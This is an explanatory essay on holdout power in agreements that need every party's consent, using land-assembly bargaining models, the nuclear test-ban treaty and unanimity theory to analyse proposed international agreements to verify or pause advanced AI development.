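# Holdout power in AI agreements that need every party's consent

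## What is holdout power, and when does a party have it?

Holdout power is the leverage a party has when others cannot complete an agreement without its consent. Economists know it best from land deals, where a developer needs every plot on a site and the last owner to sell can ask for far more than the plot is worth. States can have the same leverage over a treaty, and companies over an industry pact. It matters for AI policy because some proposed agreements on advanced AI would lose much of their value if one important state or developer stayed outside.

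Suppose three states, A, B and C, own most of the world's large AI data centres. A and B have agreed to let foreign inspectors in to count chips and check what the chips are doing. Neither will start until C accepts the same inspections, because neither wants to slow down while a rival carries on unobserved. C has no deep objection to inspectors, but it announces that it will not sign until A and B lift their controls on chip exports.

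The case is invented, but people have proposed agreements much like it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between the United States and China, starting from a plan in which each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

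In the invented case, C is a *required party*, meaning a state or company without which an agreement cannot take effect or loses most of its value. A *holdout* is a required party that withholds consent to get better terms or to stop the agreement. A required party need not be a holdout, since C could have signed on the first day. The *surplus* is what the parties gain together from agreement, compared with having none, and each party's *disagreement payoff* is what it gets if the talks fail. Being required does not guarantee C much leverage. If the agreement creates little surplus, A and B have little to offer C, and if failure would hurt C badly, its threat to walk away is hard to believe.

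### Where the need for consent comes from

A party can be required because of a voting rule, because of a legal condition in the treaty text, or because the agreement does not work in practice without that party. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 involved all three, and its history makes them fairly easy to tell apart.

Diplomats negotiated the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by a *consensus rule*, meaning that a decision passes if no participant formally objects. This is a diplomatic form of the *unanimity rule*, under which every member must agree before the group can act. India objected, which was enough to block the text. On 22 August, Australia asked the UN General Assembly to take up an identical draft, according to *History of the Treaty* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Assembly does not need consensus, so India could no longer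 block the treaty. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya opposed (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026).

But Article XIV of the treaty also delays its entry into force until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, but it was still not in force because nine of the 44 had not. Once the General Assembly had adopted the treaty, it could not bypass that clause by a vote. The negotiators could, however, have written a lower *participation threshold*, the number or set of parties that must join before an agreement takes effect.

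Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, was sure that a test ban needed India in practice: "If one nuclear-capable state stays out of this treaty, the treaty is dead," he said, according to The Independent's *India blocks treaty to ban N-tests*. His claim now looks too strong, because the treaty has been useful even though missing ratifications have kept it from taking legal force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since 1996 and none of them has signed, but Peace and Health Blog reports that every signatory has kept to the ban, and that the monitoring network, about 90% complete, has detected all of North Korea's tests.

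Disease eradication is a clearer example of practical necessity. If a single country fails to eliminate a disease, the world has not eradicated it. *Developing Eradication Investment Cases for Onchocerciasis, Lymphatic Filariasis, and Human African Trypanosomiasis* makes this point about three tropical infections. Even if a health assembly switched from unanimity to majority voting, or brought an eradication treaty into force with half its members, the infection would keep circulating in the country that refused.

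Only practical necessity therefore survives a change in the rules. Delegates who create a veto through a voting rule or a treaty clause can, at least in principle, choose a different rule or clause. In the invented case, A and B could sign a treaty that takes effect without C, but they would still face a rival whose data centres nobody inspects. Practical necessity can weaken too, but only if the facts change, such as when A and B find a new way to monitor C from outside or to deny it chips. Drafters often try to make the legal condition match the practical one. The test-ban list, for example, included its 44 states because they had nuclear programmes. But a list can easily include more states than the facts require, which gives a veto to states whose absence would have done little harm.

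Claims that a party is necessary in practice need some care, because they can also be excuses. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Bessent was treating China as a required party. The worry is real. In the scenario that Gan uses for illustration, a country six months behind catches up with a halted leader in 12 months. But a government that did not want to pause anyway would make the same argument.

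### Holdouts, free riders and hold-up

A state that stays outside an agreement may be a free rider, which wants the benefit without joining, or a holdout, which is willing to join but demands more in return. People often call both free riders. *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use* (Miceli, 2009) uses a pair of small games to formalise a comparison of the two that Cohen drew in 1991. The figures below are invented to fit Miceli's conditions.

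Suppose two neighbours can each buy a street lamp for 8, and each lamp is worth 6 to each of them. If both buy, each receives 12, pays 8 and comes out 4 ahead. If only one buys, the buyer loses 2 and the other gains 6. Each does better by not buying, whatever the other does, so neither buys a lamp.

Suppose two owners have plots worth 10 each, and a developer values the two together at 30. In Miceli's version, the sellers collect the whole gain. If both sell now, each gets 15. If one sells now and the other waits, the early seller gets 10 and the late one 20. If both wait, the delay costs 4 in total and each gets 13. Waiting pays better whatever the other owner does (20 against 15, or 13 against 10), so both wait. The developer still builds in the end, and the loss is the 4 from the delay.

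A street lamp benefits even a neighbour who paid nothing for it, but nobody can build a shopping centre on a plot whose owner has not sold. Governments therefore tax people to pay for the lamp, and use compulsory purchase (eminent domain, in American law) to make the owner sell at market value. States have no such authority over one another, which is a large part of why holdouts are harder to deal with in diplomacy than in town planning.

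A party whose participation is strictly necessary cannot free-ride on the result, because staying out prevents that result. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that in theory smallpox eradication should not have been vulnerable to free riding, even though the whole world shares the benefit. In practice, Barrett adds, the campaign struggled for money although its global benefits exceeded its costs by more than 400 to 1. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes a different case, in which elimination is not worthwhile for the last country with a disease, although the world as a whole would gain. Such a country may ask for money only to cover a real loss, but outsiders would find this hard to tell from a demand for a share of everyone else's gain.

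Hold-up occurs when one party exploits an investment that its partner has already made. *Holdups and Holdouts* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) illustrates it with an American case from 1882. A brewer had contracted for summer ice at a fixed price. After a warm winter, the market price of ice rose and the ice company refused to deliver at the contract price. The brewer paid more because its stock of beer would otherwise have spoiled.

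In their simplest model, a factory costs 40 to build, earns 90 and does 20 of harm to its neighbours. It is worth building because it earns more than the 60 of building cost and harm combined. But suppose the neighbours can shut it down once it is built. The owner has already spent the 40, so the two sides bargain over the remaining 70, which is the earnings minus the harm. If they split that equally, the owner pays the neighbours 55, which covers the 20 of harm and their 35 share. The owner then loses 5 (90 − 55 − 40), so an investor who foresees this never builds the factory.

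Economists disagree about what causes the holdout problem. Miceli and Segerson list monopoly, transaction costs and hidden information among the explanations, but they argue that it has the same cause as hold-up, a commitment that somebody cannot take back. Hold-up needs only two parties, while a holdout problem needs at least three because it arises when a buyer deals with several sellers in turn. Any overpayment to the first seller is a *sunk concession*, a payment or commitment that the buyer cannot recover if a later seller refuses. The two problems can also occur together. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), residents near a cement plant asked a court to close it. The owner was exposed to hold-up because the plant was already built, and would have had to buy off several residents separately, any of whom could have held out. The court ordered the company to pay damages instead of closing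 the plant.

A single refusal can fit any of these descriptions. Suppose C says only that it "cannot sign at this time". It may be a holdout that wants more for its signature. It may expect A and B to restrain themselves regardless, and hope to benefit from the added safety while its own laboratories carry on. It may have accepted the terms a year ago and now see that it can renegotiate, because A and B have since rebuilt their data centres to suit the inspectors. Or it may simply dislike the agreement.

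India's conduct in 1996 illustrates the difficulty. According to UNODA, India objected to the test-ban treaty's entry-into-force clause and to the lack of any commitment by the nuclear powers to disarm by a set date. The disarmament timetable could have been India's condition for signing. India could also have been a free rider, since it would have gained from other states' restraint while keeping its own right to test, which it used in 1998. A weaker reading is that this was a hold-up, since India refused after more than two years of talks, when other governments had put a great deal of work into the text. But according to a United Nations (1996) press release, India's delegate said that India had already declined to back the draft when a few countries had the clause changed to impose obligations on it. If so, others made India a required party after it had refused, and its original refusal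 cannot have been an attempt to exploit that position. The 1998 tests suggest that India valued the freedom to test for its own sake, but they do not settle the matter, because the final text contained no timetable and we don't know whether India would have signed one that did.

### Why one actor can matter so much for AI

Many international problems can be reduced even if some countries don't take part. If nine countries out of ten cut their carbon emissions, the atmosphere contains less carbon than it otherwise would. The most serious AI risks may be different, because one actor may be enough to cause a catastrophe and some protections need every capable actor to take part. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a policy group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It argues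 that a single incautious project outside the agreement could cancel out the restraint of everyone inside.

The risk of disaster grows with the number of developers who can each build a dangerous system. If twenty such developers each have a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, and those chances are independent, the chance that all twenty avoid it is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Even if nineteen of them posed no risk, the 1% risk from the twentieth would remain.

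An agreement requires a party's consent because that party can do harm, so a state with powerful chips and a careless laboratory has more bargaining power than a careful state with neither. A catastrophe would also hit the holdout, which lowers its disagreement payoff (what it gets if there is no agreement), provided it believes in the danger. A government that doubts the risk can therefore refuse more easily than one that fears it. How often AI agreements are all-or-nothing is open to dispute. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a coalition controlling the chip supply could manage without some states.

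Holdout power depends a lot on what the parties can see. A *verification regime* is the set of declarations, inspections and technical monitoring by which parties check one another's compliance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give it two main jobs for AI, which are to confirm that developers use their declared computing power as they claim and that there is no undeclared use in known or hidden data centres. They describe six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also stress tracking new chips from the factory onward, so that none reach an unmonitored site. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready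 Whenever Politicians Are*, would rely mostly on inspectors inside AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Physical inspection is feasible today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the chip-based and sensor-based layers until engineers have done much more work on them. Most of these checks also need the cooperation of the state under inspection. A state outside the agreement makes no declarations and admits no inspectors, so the others have to rely on intelligence, satellite images and supply records.

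### A running example

In a simplified example of the bargaining problem, party A is the *organiser* of a verification agreement. It assembles the agreement and offers terms to the other parties, B and C, like a developer buying adjoining plots. A gains 100 if both join and nothing if either stays out. B and C neither gain nor lose by joining, apart from what A pays them. If the talks fail, all three get zero.

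The surplus is therefore 100 and every disagreement payoff is 0. B and C are both required, and neither has a cost to recover or a principle to defend, so either would hold out only for a higher payment. B and C would each be better off with a payment of 1 than with no agreement. A would also be better off with an agreement, even if it paid 49 to each of them, or 1 to B and 98 to C. The set-up so far doesn't determine the division, which depends on the order in which A talks to the others, how long each party can wait, and whether A can recover what it has given B if C then refuses.

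## How much can the last required party take?

Most of the economic theory of holdouts was developed for land assembly, the purchase of adjoining plots for a single project. In *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, Miceli and Segerson (2011) ask whether holdouts would still arise without transaction costs and hidden information, two of the usual explanations. In their model, everyone knows what each plot is worth, the buyer bargains with the owners one at a time, and no owner can choose its place in the queue. The same method solves the running example, with A as the buyer and B and C as the owners.

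Miceli and Segerson use the Nash bargaining solution, in which the parties choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs (what each would get without a deal). If two parties divide 100 and would both get nothing without a deal, they split it equally, because 50 × 50 is 2,500 and 60 × 40 is only 2,400. Real negotiators may not behave like this. But the method treats the parties as equally skilled and equally patient, so if one still ends up with more, the reason must lie in the structure of the deal.

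### Three ways to pay B and C

Suppose A negotiates with B first and makes its concession when they sign, perhaps by shipping chips that it cannot get back. That concession is already sunk when A starts negotiating with C.

We can solve this by working backward from A's negotiation with C. By then, A has paid B and can't recover the money whether or not C signs, so the payment doesn't affect what A and C can still gain. C's signature creates 100, which they split 50–50. A and B foresee that C will take 50, so they split the remaining 50, leaving each with 25.

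Now suppose A promises B a payment P that it will owe only if C signs too. If C signs, A must pay P out of the 100, so A and C split the remaining 100 − P equally. When A and B negotiate P beforehand, each extra 1 that A promises B costs A only 0.5, because it also cuts C's payment by 0.5. A and B maximise the product of their gains, P × (100 − P)/2, which is largest when P is 50. B therefore gets 50, and A and C get 25 each.

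This result assumes that A and B consider how their price will affect C's. Miceli and Segerson analyse a very similar case, where the buyer can cancel earlier purchases or holds only options to buy. In their solution, each pair treats the other pair's price as fixed, and all three parties get a third. B's share therefore depends partly on this modelling choice, but C gains nothing from being last in either model.

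Finally, suppose all three negotiate together and nobody is bound until everyone signs. The product of three gains that add up to 100 is largest when they are equal, so each party gets 33.3.

| Terms | B (first) | C (last) | A (organiser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays B on signature and cannot recover it | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| A owes B only if C signs too | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| All three bargain at once | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

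A gets 25 under both sequential arrangements, but if C unexpectedly refuses, A loses 25 under the sunk arrangement and nothing under the other.

### More parties, and a cost of starting

Suppose A needs n other parties to sign an agreement with surplus V, and pays each of them on signature. The last party to sign gets V/2, the one before it gets V/4, and the k-th from last gets V/2^k. A keeps V/2^n, the same amount as the first party to sign gets. With five other parties and a surplus of 100, the payments in order of signature are about 3.1, 6.3, 12.5, 25 and 50, and A keeps about 3.1.

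If A owes the payments only on completion, and A and each party foresee the later prices when they bargain, the order of the shares reverses. The first party gets V/2 and the last gets V/2^n, but A still keeps only V/2^n. Contingent payment therefore doesn't protect an organiser's share when it bargains with many parties in turn. According to Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout* (2009), the economist Hongbin Cai also concluded in 2003 that the buyer's payoff falls towards zero as the number of sellers grows, even with payments contingent on completion. If everyone bargains at once, A keeps V/(n + 1), which is 16.7 with five other parties.

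A small share can stop the organiser from starting if it has to spend money before the talks begin. Suppose A must first spend 30 on designing inspections and training inspectors. The agreement creates 100, so the net gain is still 70. But in both sequential cases A would get back only 25 and lose 5, so it never begins. If all three bargain at once, A gets 33.3 and comes out 3.3 ahead. With one more required party, A's share falls to 25 and it would again lose 5. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2008), in *Multi-person Bargaining With Complementarity*, raise the same concern that a project that leaves the buyer almost nothing is unlikely to start if starting costs anything.

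This loss is hold-up, because A spends the 30 before it bargains. Miceli and Segerson show that the buyer also invests too little when it does go ahead. A buyer that keeps only 1/2^n of each extra unit of value has little reason to spend money on raising that value. The parties could avoid the loss by agreeing to share the 30 before A spends it. They would then divide 70, and each would gain 23.3.

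*Disorganization* (Blanchard and Kremer, 1997) uses the same halving to help explain why output fell so far in the former Soviet Union after central planning ended. In its example, a good passes through a chain of firms, each knowing only one supplier and one buyer. Each firm has sunk its production costs by the time it can bargain with the next. If the finished good is worth 1 and there are n steps, only (1/2)^n is left for the first firm to divide with the supplier of the raw material. With four steps that is about 0.06. A supplier who could earn 0.07 by selling to someone else would do so, and the chain would stop, even though the finished good would have been worth 1. Enforceable contracts signed before production would remove the problem, but Blanchard and Kremer point out that courts in the former Soviet Union were too weak for that, and that many firms had few assets to seize if they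 broke a contract.

The same could happen with B if its best alternative to joining is worth more than the 50 left after C's share. A could not then offer B enough to join, even though the agreement is worth 100.

### Is C more necessary than B?

The agreement fails if A, B or C refuses, so C is no more necessary than the others. One way to measure each party's contribution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It is the average value that a party adds by joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join. In each order, the first two parties add nothing and the third adds 100. Each party joins third in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 33.3. When an agreement needs n parties, including the organiser, each one's share is 1/n of the total value.

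Being required therefore doesn't by itself give one required party more than another. C gets 50 under sunk payments because A has paid B in full, with no refund, before bargaining with C. If A had gone to C first on the same terms, B would have got the 50.

A late seller's higher price doesn't by itself stop a deal. In the running example without the start-up cost, C takes half and the agreement still goes ahead. Miceli and Segerson identify three conditions that together can stop a worthwhile project:

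- the buyer bargains with several owners in turn;
- each sale is final;
- a single plot is worth less to the buyer than to its present owner, so a half-finished assembly wastes value.

The running example lacks the last condition, because B and C give up nothing by joining. Suppose instead that joining costs each of them 40, and that B's membership is worth nothing to A without C's. The agreement is still worth making, since it creates 100 at a cost of 80. But once A has paid B, A and C together can gain 60 (100 less C's cost of 40). They split this equally, so C receives 70, its cost of 40 plus a gain of 30. That leaves only 30 for B, which needs at least 40, so B refuses and the talks never start. If A could cancel its deal with B, then under Miceli and Segerson's solution B and C would receive 46.7 each, and each of the three parties would gain 6.7.

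The gap widens quickly as the number of parties grows. Suppose five parties each lose R by joining and a partial agreement is worthless. The agreement is worth making if it creates more than 5R. But if payments are made in sequence and are final, A will start only if the agreement creates at least 31R.

*Bargaining for Assembly* (Sarkar and Gupta, 2022) studies a buyer who needs only some of the available plots. A seller is critical if every workable combination includes that seller's plot, just as a required party must be part of any agreement. Suppose four plots lie in a row and a builder needs any three adjacent ones. The builder can use plots 1, 2 and 3, or plots 2, 3 and 4, so the owners of plots 2 and 3 are critical, while the owners of plots 1 and 4 have to compete with each other. Sarkar and Gupta find that a patient buyer can obtain the whole surplus within two rounds only if no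 seller is critical and at least two combinations tie for cheapest.

### Waiting to be last

So far the order of the talks has been fixed. But if A pays each party when it signs, B can see that C will get twice as much for signing last, and may delay its own talks with A so that C signs first.

*A model of seller holdout* (Menezes and Pitchford, 2004) models a buyer who wants to combine objects that belong to two sellers, either of whom can stay away from the talks at first. It defines a holdout as at least one seller missing the opening round, and shows that this can happen only if the objects are worth more together than apart. Holdout becomes more likely and more wasteful as that difference grows. *The land assembly problem revisited* (Menezes and Pitchford, 2001) traces the delay to competition between owners at the point of sale, and finds that the delay disappears if the owners cooperate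 there.

A two-period model by Miceli and Segerson (2006), in *A Bargaining Model of Holdouts and Takings*, makes it possible to work out when waiting pays. Each owner decides whether to bargain now or later, and a late finish reduces the value of the project. Anyone present in a period bargains jointly with the buyer, and sales are final. Applied to the running example with a delay cost of 10, their formulas give these payments:

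| | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both bargain now | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| B bargains now, C waits | 22.5 | 45 |
| Both wait | 30 | 30 |

As in Miceli's game with two plots, each owner gets more by waiting, whether the other owner waits (30 instead of 22.5) or not (45 instead of 33.3). Both therefore wait and get 30 each instead of the 33.3 they could have had, and A also loses 3.3.

If delay costs 40, a lone holdout gets 30, because only 60 is left to divide with A. That is less than the 33.3 from bargaining now, so both owners bargain immediately. They switch from holding out to bargaining when delay costs a third of the surplus. Miceli and Segerson conclude that holdouts become less likely as they become more costly, at least when the owners bear part of the cost. They also show that the threat of compulsory purchase would make both owners bargain immediately.

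In theory, the harm from delay depends heavily on the model. In Menezes and Pitchford's model, according to Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, the harm disappears as the parties become very patient, because a short wait barely matters to them. In Cai's *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information* (2000), one player bargains with each of the others in turn and makes binding cash offers. Even when the players are patient, there can be long delays, which grow quickly with the number of parties, and a large group may never agree.

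Delay can also arise when no individual is essential. In Iaryczower and Oliveros (2022), *Collective Hold-Up*, an organiser needs the support of some but not all members of a group, and meets them one at a time in random order. Members who settle late can extract more, so the organiser won't pay much to those who settle early, which gives members a reason to wait. If the members have enough bargaining power to cause this delay, its expected length grows without limit as the project becomes more valuable to the organiser. The members suffer too, and when the organiser values the project highly, they would be better off giving up a good deal of their bargaining power.

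### Public and secret offers

Another way to get a better result is to let everyone see the offers. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta study a buyer who needs every seller's object and makes offers to all of them at once. The sellers name their prices in the next round, and the two sides keep taking turns. The buyer pays each seller as soon as the two of them agree. The buyer can also give up at the end of any round and take a small payoff elsewhere.

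If the offers are public, the buyer does surprisingly well in one equilibrium (a set of strategies where no party gains by changing only its own). In the running example, A first offers B and C nothing. B accepts, but C refuses and asks for about half of the surplus, which A pays. The agreement is complete by the second round, and A and C each get roughly 50 while B gets nothing.

B accepts a payment of zero because it expects to get nothing anyway. If B and C both refused, A would walk away. This threat is credible because each remaining seller could insist on nearly half of the surplus, and paying both would leave A with less than it could get elsewhere. Once B has signed, C can still ask for half, because one more deal is worth about 50 to A, so A no longer wants to leave.

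A's threat to leave stops working when offers are secret. B and C each see only their own offer, and each knows that A might have made a private deal with the other, which would give A a reason to stay and finish. So neither believes that A will leave, and both hold out for a large share. A foresees this and gives up in the first round.

Public offers make an efficient deal possible but don't guarantee one, because there are other equilibria. In some of them A gets less than half, and in at least one A gives up immediately. The division in these results could also easily change if B cared at all about fairness, since B is indifferent between accepting nothing and refusing. A, the buyer, also needs an outside option. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2012) stress in the published version that holdout remains severe without one, even with public offers. For that case, Sarkar and Gupta show that the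 buyer can get at most (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) of the surplus, where δ is the fraction of its current value that a payoff keeps if it comes one round later. With δ at 0.9, that is about 5%.

Property developers often do the opposite and buy through secret agents, but they do this to hide the project itself, so that owners don't realise their plots are essential. In Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's model, sellers know about the project, and only the offers to other sellers are hidden. Governments negotiating a treaty are usually in the same position as these sellers, since each knows what the treaty is for but may not know what the others have obtained in side deals.

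The last party to sign also loses its leverage if the buyer can do well enough without it. Suppose the buyer, A, wants three other parties to join, and all three together would create 100, any two 60, and one alone nothing. Once two have signed, A can stop and keep 60, which is more than the 50 or so it could expect from bargaining with the last one. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta show that there is an equilibrium here in which A gets the entire 100 in the first round, whether its offers are public or secret. This requires the agreement without its last member to be worth more than half of the full one.

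### When is a refusal believable?

The equal splits above depend on A and C both getting nothing if the talks fail. If C would instead get 20 from failure, perhaps because it would keep a technical lead, then only 80 of the 100 is a gain from agreement. C gets its 20 plus half of the 80, or 60. If C would lose 20 from failure, it gets only 40. A party can therefore improve its terms by making failure less harmful to itself or more harmful to the others.

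An alternative that a party can take only by leaving the talks works differently. It affects the bargain only when it is better than what the party would get by staying, which economists call the outside option principle. Suppose A and C are heading for 50 each, and another partner offers A a deal worth 30. A would not leave for 30 when it can have 50, so C can ignore the offer. If the other deal is worth 60, C has to let A have at least 60.

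A more patient party can also get a larger share. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and each rejection delays the payment. If both value next round's money at 90% of today's, the first to propose gets 52.6 out of 100 and the other gets 47.4. As the rounds get shorter, the split approaches 50–50, which is one justification for the equal division used above. If A values next round's money at only 80% and C still at 90%, A gets 35.7 even when it proposes first, and C gets 64.3. A government that faces an election or fears that a rival is catching up may be in A's position.

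A threat to refuse is credible only if the party making it would want to carry it out. Suppose C demands 99 and says it will never sign for less. If A could make one final offer of 1 and commit to ending the talks if C refused, C would do better to accept, since 1 is more than nothing. Menezes and Pitchford (2000), in *The Hold-Out Problem*, note that a developer who could make such final offers to all owners at once would get the whole surplus. But A would find it hard to convince C that an offer was final, because A would still want the agreement after a refusal and would probably come back with more.

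C's refusal is easier to believe if C is only refusing for now. Even if C prefers agreement to failure, it has reason to refuse as long as it expects a better offer that will be worth the wait. This is why a state that would gain a lot from an agreement can still hold it up for months.

A party can also make its refusal credible by giving up its power to accept less. If C's parliament passes a law against signing for less than 60, and C's government cannot bypass it, A has to choose between 40 and nothing. The tactic is dangerous because A can use it too. If A's parliament passes the same law, the two demands add up to 120, and an agreement worth 100 to them fails even though both governments wanted it.

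## Why does unanimity slow agreement, and why do people defend it?

When A pays B before it bargains with C, C can take half of the surplus because of the order of the talks. A unanimity rule causes delay for other reasons, which apply even when all the members negotiate together. Yet governments often choose unanimity deliberately and resist giving it up.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known account of this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person who must choose a group's voting rule before knowing which future votes they will win. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, that person weighs two kinds of cost.

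### External costs and decision costs

External costs are what a person expects to lose when others make decisions against that person's interests. They are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. Suppose any resident can order repairs to their own street, and a citywide property tax pays for them. Each resident gets the whole benefit of a repair but pays only a small part of its cost, so the city spends far too much on roads. External costs fall as more members have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because people don't consent to a loss they can block.

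Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, plus the value of the agreements that never happen. They stay fairly low while the group can do without any particular member. If six votes out of ten are enough and one member asks for too much, the others will turn to someone else. If all ten are needed, there is nobody else to turn to, so each member has what Buchanan and Tullock call "a monopoly of an essential resource", namely consent, and can try to get the whole benefit of the agreement.

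On a graph with the number of required votes along the bottom, the curve for external costs slopes down to zero, while the curve for decision costs climbs steeply near the right-hand edge. The best rule is the one where the two costs add up to the least. With invented figures for a group of ten, it might look like this:

| Votes required | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
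| 1 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 8 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 9 | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

This group should require eight votes. But if its decisions could hurt the losers ten times as much, the total would be 105 with nine votes and 90 with all ten, so unanimity would be best. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and to accept smaller majorities for ordinary public services.

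In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock explain that people who would all gain from an agreement can still spend a lot of time and effort reaching it, because they have to divide the gain and "each individual will seek to secure the maximum gains possible for himself". Each therefore hides how much they want the agreement. This bargaining adds nothing to the total gain, since one member's larger share comes out of the others' shares. They would all have been better off if they could have agreed without it.

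Decision costs depend on how easily the group can replace a member, as well as on how many members have to agree. A club of 51 people who must all agree needs as many consents as a club of 100 that requires 51 votes, but the larger club has 49 others to approach if someone is stubborn. Buchanan and Tullock give an example from town planning. In some places, the owners of 20% of the nearby property can together block an exception to the zoning rules. A stubborn owner who has been offered compensation will hesitate to refuse it, because too few neighbours may join the protest to block the exception. An owner who could block it alone could refuse without that risk.

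The effort of reaching a decision also depends on how much the members have in common. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to bargain harder when they know little about each other's wishes and negotiating skills. Members of a very mixed group also have more to fear from losing a vote, so they may refuse any rule much short of unanimity even though unanimity is especially hard for them to reach. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that such groups should decide fewer things together. This is a problem for rival states that need a treaty, because the distrust that makes each want a veto also makes agreement harder.

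### What a veto protects

The main argument for unanimity is that no member can be made worse off without its consent. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock compare an outvoted minority to people living beside a smoky factory, since both suffer a loss they could not prevent and are not compensated for. They give the example of several owners who drill into the same oil field and might all gain from a limit on drilling. But if a majority sets the quotas, an owner with more modern equipment may get a quota that suits the others much better. That owner is safe only if every owner must approve the quotas.

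This protection matters most to weak members. A small state with a veto can stop a decision that would ruin it without needing allies, money or a fair-minded majority. It also doesn't have to prove how large its loss would be. The other members might honestly underestimate that loss, but they still have to find terms the small state accepts.

Under unanimity, a group can still adopt a change that would otherwise hurt some members, because the winners can compensate the losers. In the factory example, the residents could pay a tax that covers the cost of cleaner equipment, so the owner would have no reason to object. If the residents wouldn't pay that much even when bargaining was free and easy, Buchanan and Tullock would conclude that the smoke does less harm than it would cost to remove.

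On this view, the only good reason to accept less than unanimity is the time and effort needed to reach a unanimous decision. People can unanimously agree to use majority voting for certain kinds of decision if each expects the time and effort saved to outweigh the votes they will lose. A government that accepts majority voting on these terms has consented to the rule, even if it dislikes some of the results.

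### The harm that is already there

The political scientist Douglas Rae challenged the premise of this argument in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). A veto protects people against changes, he argued, but some people are already being harmed without their consent. He cited an earlier remark by Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom that a government chooses a policy even when it does nothing. He added that a rule of universal consent would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat when someone else's sick child needed food.

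Rae concludes that it is impossible, even in principle, to give everyone a right of consent. In the smoky factory example, the residents have to live with something they reject if the smoke continues, and the owner may have to do the same if it stops. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide whose consent counts, and a unanimity rule favours whoever prefers things as they are. Compensation only partly solves this, because the residents have to pay the factory to stop harming them, and people with nothing to offer cannot do that.

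A small island state losing land to the sea is in a similar position. It can veto a climate treaty that would harm it further, but it can't use its veto to make other countries cut emissions.

*Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, a later discussion of Buchanan's work, calls the objection serious and divides it into two parts. The first is that the existing arrangement needs far less support than any alternative. In a group of ten, one vote is enough to keep it, while replacing it takes all ten. The second is that people who happen to like the existing arrangement get more power than those who don't.

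The members who use a veto are not always weak, and their cause is not always good. John C. Calhoun, the nineteenth-century American politician and defender of slavery, wanted each major interest to be able to block national policy. Rae points out that Calhoun developed this theory when the South was losing ground in federal policy. Rae also quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that if the United States wanted to end a war and its ally did not, the ally could more easily prevent peace by bribery when peace required more than a simple majority. Under unanimity, a foreign government needs to win over only one member.

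Rae admits that other rules also miss worthwhile changes. He sets aside what he calls essential coalitions, such as cartels and alliances between roughly equal powers, where nobody gets the benefit if any member leaves. A national government can often punish, ignore or replace those who disagree, but these coalitions cannot, so they have to proceed by consensus whatever their written rules. The invented AI agreement is such a coalition, so Rae's objection to written vetoes has little bearing on it.

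### Demands fixed in advance

Buchanan and Tullock argued in words that unanimity leads to tough bargaining. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, provide a mathematical model of one way this could happen. At least three parties divide a fixed gain, and each round has four steps:

1. Each party announces the smallest share that it will accept in that round.
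2. Each announcement either binds the party or fails, independently of the others and with a known probability.
3. Everyone sees which announcements bind, and one party, chosen at random, proposes a division.
4. The others vote. A bound party has to reject anything below its announced minimum. If too few accept, a new round begins, and the gain is worth less because of the delay.

A government might commit itself by making public statements that turn voters against any concession, a tactic Thomas Schelling described in 1956. The commitment might fail if new evidence gives the government an excuse to change its position. Miettinen and Vanberg mention Turkey's public stance on Finland's and Sweden's applications to join NATO as a recent example of aggressive commitment.

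Suppose A, B and C must all agree on how to divide 100. Each party commits to a demand, each commitment has a 50% chance of binding, and a payoff keeps 90% of its value if delayed one round. If each party demands 33.3, the demands are compatible and the parties agree at once. But a party whose commitment has failed will accept 30, which is what it expects from waiting (90% of 33.3). The proposer can then keep the other 3.3.

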